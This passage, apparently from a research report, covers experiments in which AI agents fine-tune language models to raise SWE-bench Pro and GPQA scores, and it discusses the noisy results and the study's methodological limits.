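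The more successful runs tended to have a correct diagnosis of the missing ability, data checked by running code or comparing answers, and training examples that matched the behaviour being tested. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, training on invented examples of finishing a task lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 8% to 7%, while training on real endings from successful attempts raised it to 9%. These differences are weak evidence because they amount to one or two tasks out of 100.

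In a separate experiment, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve the same model. The trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 8% to 22% over several attempts, but the untrained model had scored 33%. The best attempt was a deliberate test that barely changed the model, using one short example and one training step. Its score should have been close to 33%, so the 11-point gap probably came from chance or a difference in how the two versions were run. The same problem makes it hard to tell how much the other attempts harmed the model.

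The main results also come from one run per setting, and the agents chose their checkpoints on the same tasks that produced the final scores. Scores could change a lot when a model was retested on the same tasks, and one model's GPQA score fell from 64% to 52%. All the training was SFT aimed at raising benchmark scores, so the study doesn't show whether agents could build good preference pairs or notice an opposite fault that no benchmark measures.
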